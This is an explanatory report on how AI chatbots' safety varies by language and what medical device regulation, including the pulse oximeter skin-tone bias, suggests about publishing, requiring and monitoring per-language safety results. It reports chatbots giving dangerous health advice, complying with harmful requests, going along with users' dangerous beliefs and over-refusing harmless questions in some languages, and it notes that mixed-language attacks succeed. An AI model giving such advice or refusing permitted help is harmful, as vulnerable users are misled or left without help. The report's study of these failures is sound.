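# Reporting and requiring AI safety performance by language: what medical device regulation can teach

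## The question and the background it needs

AI chatbots answer questions in hundreds of languages, but their developers test them for safety mostly in English and a few other widely written languages. Regulators of medical devices and diagnostic tests have long dealt with a similar problem, in which a product can work well on average but less well for one group of patients. For example, pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood, work less well on darker skin. The regulators' rules and advice cover which patients a maker should study, which results it should publish, how well the product must perform and what the maker must watch for after the sale. The question is which of these tools would also work for languages, what evidence supports using them and what they would cost.

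Suppose a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss cannot see a doctor because they are undocumented, so they ask a chatbot. Together, these symptoms can point to tuberculosis or lymphoma, both of which need prompt treatment. *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports tests of this request by Respond Crisis Translation, a group of translators who work with refugees. Every run in a language other than English produced a list of herbal remedies. In English, Google's Gemini sometimes refused to give the list, warned that the symptoms were serious and advised professional care, but it never refused in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish.

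The case comes from Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), a dataset of 655 evaluations in which native speakers judged answers from three models. One scenario cannot show how often this happens, and the developers have since released newer models. Still, Gemini was able to give the safer answer in English but did not give it when the language changed. Even in English it gave that answer only some of the time, so English is a convenient point of comparison and not a standard of good performance.

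### How developers make a model safe

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, describes the stages of building one. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and acquires broad knowledge, some of it dangerous. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. In adversarial training, developers write requests designed to draw out harmful answers and train the model to refuse them.

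A finished product usually has further protection outside the model. A filter, or "guardrail", is a separate program that checks the user's message before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user, and blocks anything that breaks a written policy. After release, the company can monitor how people use the product and fix problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, describe this layering as defence-in-depth, in which each layer has gaps that the next is meant to cover.

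Each of these layers depends on language. Raters can only judge answers they can read. Adversarial training needs specific examples of failure, which somebody has to find in each language. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* points out that many filters are themselves language models. A filter may therefore be weak in the same languages as the model behind it. Some of what a model learns from English safety training carries over to other languages, but how much depends on the model. In the test set *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), the top scorers did as well across its four languages as in English alone, and most others did slightly worse.

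When a product fails in some language, the fault may therefore lie in the model, the filter or both. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. A regulator would also have to decide whether to require tests of the model, the product or both, since a company can sell one model inside many products, each with different filters.

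### Why most of the work is in English

The supply of digital text explains much of the difference in AI performance between languages. According to Respond Crisis Translation, English makes up more than half of the content on the internet, and the next most common language about 5%. A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training and testing models. A language with many speakers can still be low-resource. Pashto is an example, with tens of millions of speakers, while Icelandic has fewer than half a million and is comparatively well supplied.

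To test whether a model gives dangerous help with chemistry in a given language, a developer needs someone who knows both the chemistry and the language. The Frontier Model Forum lists the scarcity of such people among the main obstacles. Translating an English test is cheaper, but the translated test covers the dangers its original authors had in mind. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. A health test translated from English may therefore leave out questions that Indian users ask.

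The imbalance reinforces itself because researchers build on existing tests. A 2025 survey, cited in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), counted 144 safety datasets, of which 113 were entirely in English. Companies' reports show a similar pattern. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but developers reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages for only five. A company may have done this work without reporting it, but a buyer has no way of telling.

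### What counts as a failure, and for whom

An unsafe response is an answer that a judge, human or automated, finds harmful under a stated set of rules. The unsafe response rate is the share of test prompts that produce one. Many harmful answers contain nothing offensive or forbidden. Respond Crisis Translation's linguists found a Farsi answer that advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. The same advice would suit a tourist who had lost a passport, but it could lead to a refugee's arrest or worse. A judge who knew the language but not the situation would probably rate the answer safe.

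The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request as if it were harmful. For example, a nurse might ask for the highest safe dose of a painkiller and get a lecture on overdoses instead. Safety performance is how often a model avoids harmful answers and handles dangerous situations properly on a stated set of tests. Any measure of it has to count both failures, because a model that refused every message in Pashto would have an unsafe response rate of zero on many tests but would be useless to people who write in Pashto.

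Those people form a language community, meaning everyone who uses a service in a given language or variety of it. They need not share a country or an ethnicity. Speakers of Sorani Kurdish in Iraq, Iran and Germany belong to one community, and a person who writes to a chatbot in Arabic at home and in French at work belongs to two. The comparison with medicine is weaker here, because a patient's skin is the same whichever oximeter is used, while a speaker can change language in the middle of a sentence.

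Many people mix two or more languages in one message or conversation, which is called code-switching. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes it as part of everyday use in much of the world, for instance between Hindi and English. Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, give a message of quiet despair in several forms. The English version is "I feel like I am just waiting rather than living." A speaker of Urdu might type "Mujhe lagta hai main jee nahi raha, bas wait kar raha hoon", which puts the English word "wait" in an Urdu sentence and writes the Urdu in Latin letters instead of its usual script. A safety test in English or formal written Urdu would contain nothing like it.

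### The parts of medical device regulation that matter

Most chatbots are not legally medical devices, because their makers do not market them for diagnosis or treatment. Device regulation is relevant as a source of methods that regulators have tried, and these methods start with a declaration by the maker.

That declaration, called the intended use, states the purpose and population for which the maker offers the device and must supply evidence. A company might declare that its blood test detects heart attacks in adults who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. It then needs evidence from such patients, but not from children. General-purpose chatbots have no real counterpart to this declaration. A model will attempt a reply in almost any language a user types, whether or not the developer lists that language as supported. A rule on languages would need some substitute for the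 declaration, because otherwise a developer could escape the rule by declaring very few languages.

Premarket review is a regulatory check of a product before it goes on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out the review and exempts most low-risk devices. In the European Union, reviews are done by notified bodies, which are organisations that national authorities designate to assess products. Riskier devices require more evidence. For many moderate-risk devices, the FDA asks whether the new product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it can also let a weakness in the older design pass review again in the new product.

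Labelling covers the instructions, warnings and performance figures that come with a device. It can state that the maker never tested the product in pregnant women, and leave the doctor to decide whether to use it. The closest equivalent in AI is the system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests it ran on a model before release.

Trials before sale are too small and too controlled to reveal every harm, which is why post-market surveillance exists. It means collecting evidence of harm after a product goes on sale and acting on that evidence. American manufacturers must tell the FDA, normally within 30 days, after learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The findings can lead to a new warning or a recall.

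Statutes and regulations are binding, and a manufacturer that breaks them can lose the right to sell. Guidance explains how the regulator interprets the law and what evidence it expects, but a manufacturer may take another route if it also satisfies the law. The FDA marks its guidance documents as nonbinding. They still carry weight in practice, because the agency that issues them also decides on applications, and a manufacturer that departs from them has to justify doing so.

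AI companies' promises about language testing carry less weight than even guidance, because no regulator backs them. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies signed commitments that Fortune (2026) describes as voluntary. One of them, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, is about jointly developing datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages. It would help build tests but does not oblige companies to pass them. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the commitment as the first of its kind but worry that it may become a box-checking exercise.

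### Three separate obligations

A legislature that wanted to go further could require a developer to publish its safety results for each language, to reach a minimum in each language, or to monitor harm in each language after release. Any one of these duties could become law without the others, though people who argue for "multilingual safety" often don't distinguish them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of test prompts in English and 7% in Pashto. Under a duty to publish, the company must release both numbers but may carry on as before. A safety floor is an absolute minimum that every covered language must reach. If the law allows up to 5% unsafe answers, the company must improve the Pashto service or withdraw it. A gap limit caps the difference between languages, here five percentage points, regardless of how safe the model is in either one. A duty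 to monitor requires the company to collect complaints and incidents by language and act on them, with no test score needed. Monitoring might reveal the herbal remedies, which a standard set of test prompts could easily miss.

In medical device regulation, publication corresponds to labelling, the minimum standard to premarket review, and monitoring to post-market surveillance. As in medicine, these duties reach different people. A Pashto speaker in a refugee camp will probably never open a system card. Publication protects that person only if somebody else, perhaps an aid organisation choosing a chatbot, reads the figures and acts on them. A minimum standard works even if nobody outside the regulator learns the results.

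Parts of this programme already have support. The Frontier Model Forum, which is concerned with weapons and cyberattacks, wants evaluators to report results by language instead of combining them into a single score. It also suggests that low-resource languages might get a "minimum safety floor" where fuller testing isn't feasible. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed evaluation data periodically. However, the Forum is describing good practice, and neither proposal is law.

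### Two reasons for a rule

The plainer reason is to protect the people who speak the language. If a chatbot gives worse advice on chest pain in Pashto, Pashto speakers bear the harm. How much harm they suffer depends on how many of them use the service, what they ask and how often the answer is unsafe, so a regulator with this aim would start with languages in which many people seek help on serious matters.

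Misuse is a different reason, because someone who wants dangerous help from a model will ask in the language where its safeguards are weakest. The victims may live anywhere and speak any language. A single poorly protected language is enough for misuse, so the number of ordinary users who speak it hardly matters, and a good average across languages is not reassuring. The Frontier Model Forum likewise holds that tests of deliberate attack should cover a broader range of languages than ordinary usage would justify.

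The lessons from medical device regulation are almost entirely about protecting a language's speakers. An oximeter that misreads dark skin endangers the patient wearing it, and nobody can use that error to harm a third person. Device regulators have therefore had little reason to ask whether publishing a weakness might help someone exploit it.

The two aims can also conflict for a developer. The easiest defence against misuse through a low-resource language is to make the model refuse more in that language, but its speakers then have more harmless requests refused too. Publishing results creates a similar conflict. A table of unsafe response rates by language would help an aid organisation choose a chatbot, but it would also help an attacker choose which language to try first. The Forum proposes being open about methods and aggregate results while keeping sensitive test items private. However,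 it also wants results published by language, which would still reveal how the languages rank.

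## How much safety varies between languages

The case for any of these duties depends on how much safety differs between languages. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the differences are often large, but they don't follow a consistent ranking, and some models do worst in English. Other models look safe in a language only because they can hardly write it. Safety can also differ much more between models than between two languages in the same model.

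Published safety research focuses mainly on English, as the safety datasets do. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. In 2020, six safety papers covered English alone and one covered any other language. By 2024, the counts were 118 and 35. Chinese was the second most studied language but appeared about a tenth as often as English, and Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered around 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers did not state which language they studied. The review searched one family of conferences for the words "safe" and "safety", so the exact counts matter less than the widening gap.

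African languages have had even less attention. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers on safety in low-resource or multilingual settings, selected from about 1,500. They found only a handful of safety tests for African languages, compared with a growing number for South and Southeast Asian languages. They excluded studies not written in English, so they may have missed local work.

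### Twelve South Asian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), one of the more detailed tests, used 500 prompts about caste, religion, health rumours, politics and other sensitive matters in South Asia. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls. Researchers wrote the prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers in total, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Nepali. Ten models answered every prompt in every language, producing 60,000 answers. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

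Overall, 50.5% of the answers were safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous, but the models differed greatly. The table gives results for seven of them. The last column is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's share of safe answers across the 12 languages. A high number means that this share varied a lot from one language to another.

| Model | Unsafe (%) | Refusal (%) | Ambiguous (%) | Spread across languages |
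|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6 | 27.1 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama 4 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 11.7 |
| Cohere Command A | 12.9 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.7 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.5 | 35.3 | 6.4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 49.5 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 4.0 |

Qwen1.5-7B varied least in safety between languages of the ten models, but it was also the least safe. It gave unsafe answers about half the time, and its share of safe answers was low in every language. A rule that limited only the gap between languages would favour such a model over Llama 4, which was far safer but varied more.

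Averages can also mislead because the model with the best average may be less safe in a particular language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* reworked older results for four models from 2022 and 2023, scored from 0 to 100 for harmlessness. ChatGPT had the best average over ten languages, 85.6, but scored only 62.6 in Bengali. PaLM 2 averaged 82.2 and never fell below 70.1, so a Bengali speaker who chose ChatGPT over PaLM 2 for its higher average would have got the less safe product. Vicuna averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

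The most quoted result of *IndicSafe* is that a model's answers to all 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. This strict criterion can make safety seem to vary more between languages than it does, because one different label is enough to count as disagreement. If a model earned its usual label 84% of the time in each language, independently, all 12 labels would match only about one time in eight. The labels also separate "safe" from "refusal", so a model that explained in Hindi why shoplifting is wrong but declined to answer in Tamil would count as inconsistent, even though both answers are harmless.

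Two other features of the test probably made the languages that models handle less well look worse. The judge was told to count factually incorrect answers as unsafe, so some of the unsafe answers may be ordinary mistakes. The researchers also cut every answer off at 200 tokens (the fragments into which a model splits text). Models usually need more tokens for a sentence in a script they have seen less often, so answers in those scripts would break off sooner. In one of their examples, the judge labelled a Kannada answer ambiguous because it broke off before taking a position. Ambiguous answers were especially common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, while Hindi and Marathi had more safe ones.

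*IndicSafe* is therefore good evidence that models behave differently across South Asian languages, but weaker evidence of how dangerous those differences are. It also provides little evidence of how behavior in these languages differs from behavior in English, because all 60,000 answers were to prompts in the 12 South Asian languages.

### English is not always the safest language

Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) did include English in *LinguaSafe*, a test with 45,000 entries in 12 languages, some taken from native websites and others translated or adapted from English. They gave nine models a vulnerability score in each language, where lower is safer. The score averages how poorly a model recognised harmful content in multiple-choice questions and how often it gave unsafe answers to users' requests.

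GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English, 24.5 in Bengali and 30.5 in Hungarian, where lower scores are safer. Hungarian has more digital text than Bengali, so the amount of text available cannot fully explain the differences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English, 28.3 in Hungarian and 5.9 in Thai. English was the safest language for only four of the nine models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-7B.

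These scores include a multiple-choice part, on which the models did worse than when they had to answer requests. The scores are therefore not rates of unsafe responses, and a user would probably get fewer unsafe answers than they suggest. Claude scored excellently in Thai and Arabic, but it was also unusually likely to treat harmless prompts in those languages as dangerous. Ning and colleagues suggest that its training may have lacked examples in Thai and Arabic of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

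In a much more intensive test, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*) put 315 mostly harmful requests in ten languages to 16 models from five companies. They ran most of the models at several randomness settings, which made 61 configurations, and repeated every request ten times, collecting 1.9 million answers. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% for the best configuration to 28.1% for the worst.

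GPT models often followed the expected pattern and were least safe in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Counting each model once gives about the same proportion, six out of 16. The order of the languages hardly matters for DeepSeek, because its unsafe response rate was around 3% overall. It does matter for Grok, whose versions that answer without reasoning first gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

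Failure to understand the Bengali doesn't seem to explain Grok's results. Zhang and colleagues used another model to look for answers that showed a lack of understanding. Only 2.2% did, and removing them changed the unsafe response rates by less than one percentage point. On a second set of prompts, English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, with more GPT models and fewer Grok models among them than on the first set. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for this pattern.

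This result is a problem for any rule that uses English as its standard. Grok's safety in Bengali looks remarkably good compared with its safety in English, even though it gave unsafe answers to almost one in five harmful requests in Bengali.

### Refusals that protect nobody

A model can also have a low unsafe response rate because it handles a language poorly. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a perfect result on the usual measure. A second model rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality. The first model often had not engaged with the Hausa at all, and it was unhelpful 74.4% of the time on harmless Hausa prompts.

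A model whose Hausa is too poor to form a coherent paragraph cannot produce a dangerous one. This accidental protection will disappear as the model's Hausa improves, unless someone trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Better support for a language could therefore raise a model's rate of unsafe responses even as it makes the model more useful.

The same thing happens in other African languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) tests models in ten of them, including Amharic, Yoruba, Wolof and isiZulu, with about 1,000 prompts for each. Every local scenario comes with both harmless and harmful requests, so a model cannot do well by reacting to the topic alone. When models failed to help with a harmful request, it was often because their answers were too garbled to be useful.

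Some models switch language instead. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), one model answered reliably in French, Portuguese and Swahili but frequently failed or answered in English when used in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara. An English answer may suit a person who reads both languages, but even sound advice in English is almost useless to someone with an urgent question who reads only Tigrinya.

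Over-refusal also varied by language. The harmless controls in *IndicSafe* included questions such as what the capital of Kerala is. Mistral-7B refused 77 of the 125 controls in Punjabi. Qwen1.5-7B refused 42 in Hindi, although Hindi is among the best supported of the 12 languages, and Llama 4 refused 29 in Telugu. Grok-3 and GPT-4o Mini refused the fewest.

Many speakers would notice refusals like these in daily use, because nearly everybody asks chatbots ordinary questions, while few people ask how to commit a crime.

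### Where the differences come from

The shortage of digital text affects safety training itself. For *The Language Barrier* (2024), researchers translated one set of safety training data into different languages and trained a model on each version. Training in a high-resource language reduced harmful answers, but training in a low-resource language made little or no difference, probably because a model has to handle a language reasonably well before it can learn from examples in it.

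*MPO* (2025) reports a related weakness in three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models favoured safe answers over unsafe ones less strongly in lower-resource languages, and the strength of this preference partly predicted how often attacks succeeded in a language. The sample was only 100 prompts, machine-translated into each language.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of models to see whether safety learned in English carries over to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful English prompts and subtract the average for many safe ones. This gives r(English), a direction in the model's internal space that earlier research has linked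 to refusing.

They then did the same subtraction in, say, Twi to get r(Twi), and worked out how much of the English direction it contained:

retained signal = [r(Twi) · r(English)] ÷ [r(English) · r(English)] × 100%

The dots stand for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A value of 100% would mean harmful prompts in Twi push the model towards refusal as strongly as harmful prompts in English do. Zero would mean they don't push it towards refusal at all, and a negative value would mean they push it away from refusal.

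The retained signal was below 10% in nearly every combination of model and language. For direct translations into Twi it ranged from 3.7% to 8.6%, and in Hausa it was close to zero in all three models with published figures. Swahili was the exception in Llama, at 27%, but it was minus 7% in Mistral. The values changed only slightly when native speakers rewrote the prompts to sound more local, which suggests that the problem arises from the language itself, before cultural references play a part.

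Garbled output accounts for some of the failures, but in at least one case Mistral correctly interpreted a harmful request and complied with it in fluent, grammatical Swahili.

Oppong and colleagues tested only small models, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whose developers had not specifically trained them for safety in African languages. Models also tend to break Amharic into tiny fragments, which may distort the measurements. Oppong and colleagues describe their results as correlations, and other researchers have found that better-supported languages share a common refusal direction. Their result therefore applies to small models in poorly supported languages and may not hold for the largest commercial models.

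Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes with a statistical method from exam marking, called item response theory. A pupil can get a question wrong because the pupil is weak, because the question is hard, or because its wording is unfair to some pupils. In the same way, they model the chance that a model responds safely to a particular request in a particular language as:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

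The first bracket describes the model. θ is its general safety, and δ is how much better or worse it does in this language. The second bracket describes the task. β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every request, and τ is the extra difficulty specific to this request in this language. α measures how well the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability.

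In an invented example with α at 1, θ at 2 and everything else at zero, the model responds safely 88% of the time. If the language adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every request, and this request is another 0.5 harder in that language, the figure drops to 73%. An ordinary unsafe response rate would show the drop but not its cause, which matters because the remedies differ. A low δ calls for the developer to do more safety training in the language, whereas a high τ may only mean that somebody should check the translation of one prompt.

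The effects specific to individual requests were substantial. In Javanese, 44% of requests were harder than in English, even after accounting for the language's general effect. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest effects tended to involve theft, weapons and other physical harms, while requests about discrimination varied less between languages. In low-resource languages, models were also more likely to give a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next.

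Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it produced some of the most extreme cases. For example, one English prompt asks how to hot-wire a car, while the Bengali version asks how to heat one. Models were much less likely to refuse the Bengali question, which made Bengali look less safe than it was. Native speakers checked 945 translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found at least noticeable problems in 11% of them. The dataset still contained these faults after other researchers had used it for years.

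Culture may account for more of the variation. The native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ and saw a cultural mismatch in 12. For example, a request for somebody's US Social Security number means little in a country without such numbers. But 30 prompts is a small sample. Language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ, so a regulator cannot assume that one remedy, such as more training data, would close the gap everywhere.

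### Newer models and open-weight models

Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% in high-resource languages. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, small GPT models from 2024 and 2025 gave unsafe answers to only 4% to 7% of requests across ten languages. The two studies used different prompts and methods, so the numbers do not measure a trend, but they make it unlikely that the gap in OpenAI's products is still as large as it was in 2023.

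The models with the best overall results have little room for a large gap between languages. In *IndicSafe*, Grok-3 gave 59 unsafe answers out of 6,000, or 1.0%. Even if all 59 had been in one language, its unsafe response rate in that language would have been 12%, still well below the averages for Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B across all 12 languages. Similarly, the top scorers in *AIR-BENCH Live* did as well in four languages as in English alone.

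However, newer models are not always safer. Zhang and colleagues ran the same requests through successive versions of some models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave unsafe answers to 3.5% of them in its best configuration, while a preview version of its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, gave unsafe answers to 11.8% in its worst. Changing the randomness setting moved the newer model's rate by only about one percentage point, so it cannot explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did slightly worse than the much older Claude 3 Haiku. A regulator therefore cannot expect each new release to fix the problem, although these figures cover all ten languages together and don't show whether the gap between languages grew.

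A good result on one safety test does not guarantee a good result on another. Grok-3 was the safest model in *IndicSafe*, but versions of its successor, Grok 4, were the least safe in the other study. The prompts differed; *IndicSafe* concentrates on social and political harm and includes many harmless questions. A company could therefore publish a table of good results from one test even if its model did badly on another.

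In *AfriGuard*, the models that were better at recognising harmful requests often had larger gaps between English and African languages. Weak models perform poorly in every language, while stronger ones improve most in the languages they handle best. The gap can therefore widen even when performance improves in every language.

It is still unclear whether the gap is closing in the strongest models of late 2026. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and many are the smaller, cheaper versions that researchers can afford to query thousands of times. Developers can more easily test their largest models, but only a few of the reports in the 2025 survey described any safety work in several languages.

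Open-weight models were not consistently more or less safe than closed ones in these results. The two worst performers in *IndicSafe* had open weights, but so did Llama 4, which gave far fewer unsafe answers than the closed GPT-4o Mini. In *LinguaSafe*, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B did better on average than the closed Gemini 2.0 Flash. Size, age and the developer's choices seem to matter at least as much as whether the weights are public.

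Outside developers can modify open-weight models, unlike closed ones, and adapting one is a natural way to serve a language that the large companies neglect. But Lemofouet and colleagues report research in which training a model on a new language weakened its safeguards, even when the training text was entirely harmless. A well-meaning group that makes a model fluent in Igala could therefore also make it less safe.

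Existing filters are poor at catching what the adapted model lets through. Azime and colleagues asked specialised filter models to sort prompts in African languages into safe and unsafe. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 100% and falls with both missed dangers and false alarms. Nearly half of the filters scored 53% or less. Random guessing would score about 50%, because roughly half of the prompts were unsafe. General-purpose models did better than the specialised filters.

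*AfriGuard* also showed that the weakness can be repaired. After training on its examples, small filters performed about as well as models up to 30 times their size. Training chatbots on examples of good and bad requests in these languages also made them substantially safer. A modest amount of well-made data therefore appears to improve safety considerably, although the tests used the same kind of prompts as the training, so performance on real conversations may be lower.

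### From test scores to harm

These studies measure how often a model gives unsafe answers to test prompts. They don't measure how many speakers of a language ask similar questions, act on the answers, or are harmed.

The prompts often don't reflect what ordinary people ask. Most are requests for help with something harmful, but some seem harmless. Zhang and colleagues had a model rate how harmful the 315 requests in their dataset looked, and it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card online. A model that refuses to answer this question is scored as safe, even though it has failed to help a worried customer.

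Researchers have begun to choose more realistic prompts. *TukaBench* (2026) includes 343 prompts about harms that journalists and academics have documented in Africa, such as religious scams, election disinformation and violence against women. These prompts are more likely to cover dangers people actually face, but the documented cases did not necessarily involve a chatbot.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing multilingual tests for reducing safety to whether the model refuses. Such tests miss conversations in which a user holds a dangerous belief and the model goes along with it. For example, a parent might write that the local healer's powder has replaced their child's insulin and ask how to store it. The request gives the model no reason to refuse, but a safe answer would say that the child needs insulin urgently.

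There is little direct evidence on health advice, and it comes from small collections of examples. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Isa Inuwa-Dutse's 2025 study of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. In Hausa, the model recommended toxic local products and presented them as safe for people. This finding and the herbal remedies that Respond Crisis Translation found are the closest there is to evidence of an incident. In both cases, a model gave advice that could injure someone, but neither source identifies a person who followed it. *IndicSafe* has only 45 prompts on health misinformation in each language, so one changed answer moves a model's result by more than two percentage points.

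There is even less evidence on crises. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models handled requests about self-harm comparatively well. Across all languages, 94.6% of their answers were safe, and few of the largest language-specific gaps involved these requests. But the prompts mostly test whether a model withholds dangerous information and don't test whether it notices despair in an indirect remark, such as the Urdu message about waiting instead of living.

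The lack of confirmed injuries is weak evidence that speakers of languages like Hausa are safe. They may never learn that the advice they got was bad, and may have nobody to report it to. For now, a regulator would have to act on the evidence that models give unsafe advice, without knowing how many people that advice has hurt. The evidence of harm is stronger for over-refusal and garbled answers, because failing to get help with a harmless question is itself a loss to the person who asked.

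The tests are more realistic for misuse, since attackers do send requests like the ones tested. Besides the 2023 result for GPT-4, Lemofouet and colleagues report that attacks mixing languages succeeded 67% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 40% of the time against GPT-4. Both models are now old. In these studies, an attack also counts as successful if a judge finds the answer harmful, even if the answer is too vague or inaccurate to help anyone commit a crime.

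## Pulse oximeters and skin colour

The closest medical model for a rule on gaps between groups is the test criteria the FDA proposed for pulse oximeters in January 2025. The agency wants to limit both a device's overall error and how much that error differs between people with light and dark skin. The proposal came decades after the first reports of the problem, and it is still a draft.

### How pigment can distort a reading

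Oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in the blood, that is carrying oxygen. In healthy people it is usually 95% or higher. To measure it exactly, a doctor has to take blood from an artery and put it through an analyser. A pulse oximeter estimates it in seconds without a needle.

The device shines red and infrared light through a finger and measures how much comes out. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared light, and haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red. Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but each heartbeat pushes a little extra blood into the arteries, so the arterial part of the signal rises and falls with the pulse. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part. It then divides the result for red by the result for infrared:

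R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

The maker tests volunteers to find how R relates to blood oxygen saturation, and stores the relationship in the device. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.6 gives a reading of 95% and an R of 1.2 gives 80%.

The division doesn't fully cancel out the effect of pigment, even though pigment absorbs the same amount of light throughout the heartbeat. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found in experiments on live pigs that pigment weakened the red signal's response to changes in oxygen. As a result, R rises less than it should when oxygen falls. If R reached 1.08 instead of 1.2, the display would show 83% instead of 80%.

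One suspected cause is the light source. Most oximeters emit a band of wavelengths, and melanin, the dark pigment in skin, absorbs some of them more than others, which changes the mix of light that reaches the blood. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (2026) calculates that an oximeter unaffected by melanin would miss 83% fewer cases of low oxygen in Black patients and 65% fewer in White patients. It proposes using single-wavelength light sources. These figures are model predictions, but they suggest that makers could narrow the gap without making the device worse for anyone.

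### From the laboratory to the hospital

In the standard laboratory test, healthy volunteers breathe gas with less and less oxygen while researchers compare the oximeter's readings with samples of arterial blood. The systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* reports that the first two volunteer studies found no inaccuracy related to skin tone. But those studies only checked whether the readings were correlated with the true values, and an oximeter that always reads three points too high would still be perfectly correlated with them. Of the later volunteer studies, four found that oximeters overestimated oxygen in people with dark skin, one found an underestimate and one found larger errors.

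In the best known of these experiments, Bickler and colleagues reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in healthy dark-skinned volunteers. According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, the same group later found that the error was greatest when true saturation was below 80%. Few patients stay at such low levels for long, so it remained unclear how much the error mattered in ordinary care.

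In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan published a much larger comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using hospital patients' records. They looked at readings between 92% and 96%, which many doctors would find acceptable, and counted how often a blood sample taken within ten minutes showed a true saturation below 88%. Doctors call this occult hypoxaemia, low oxygen that the oximeter missed.

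Reassuring readings were wrong about three times as often for Black patients as for White patients. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 88 of 749 reassuring readings from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6%). In intensive care records from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation hardly changed them.

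The study used patients' self-reported race and did not measure their skin colour. It also combined readings from different makes of oximeter, so a hospital cannot use it to decide which ones to avoid. A very ill patient's oxygen level can change in ten minutes, although this should affect both groups.

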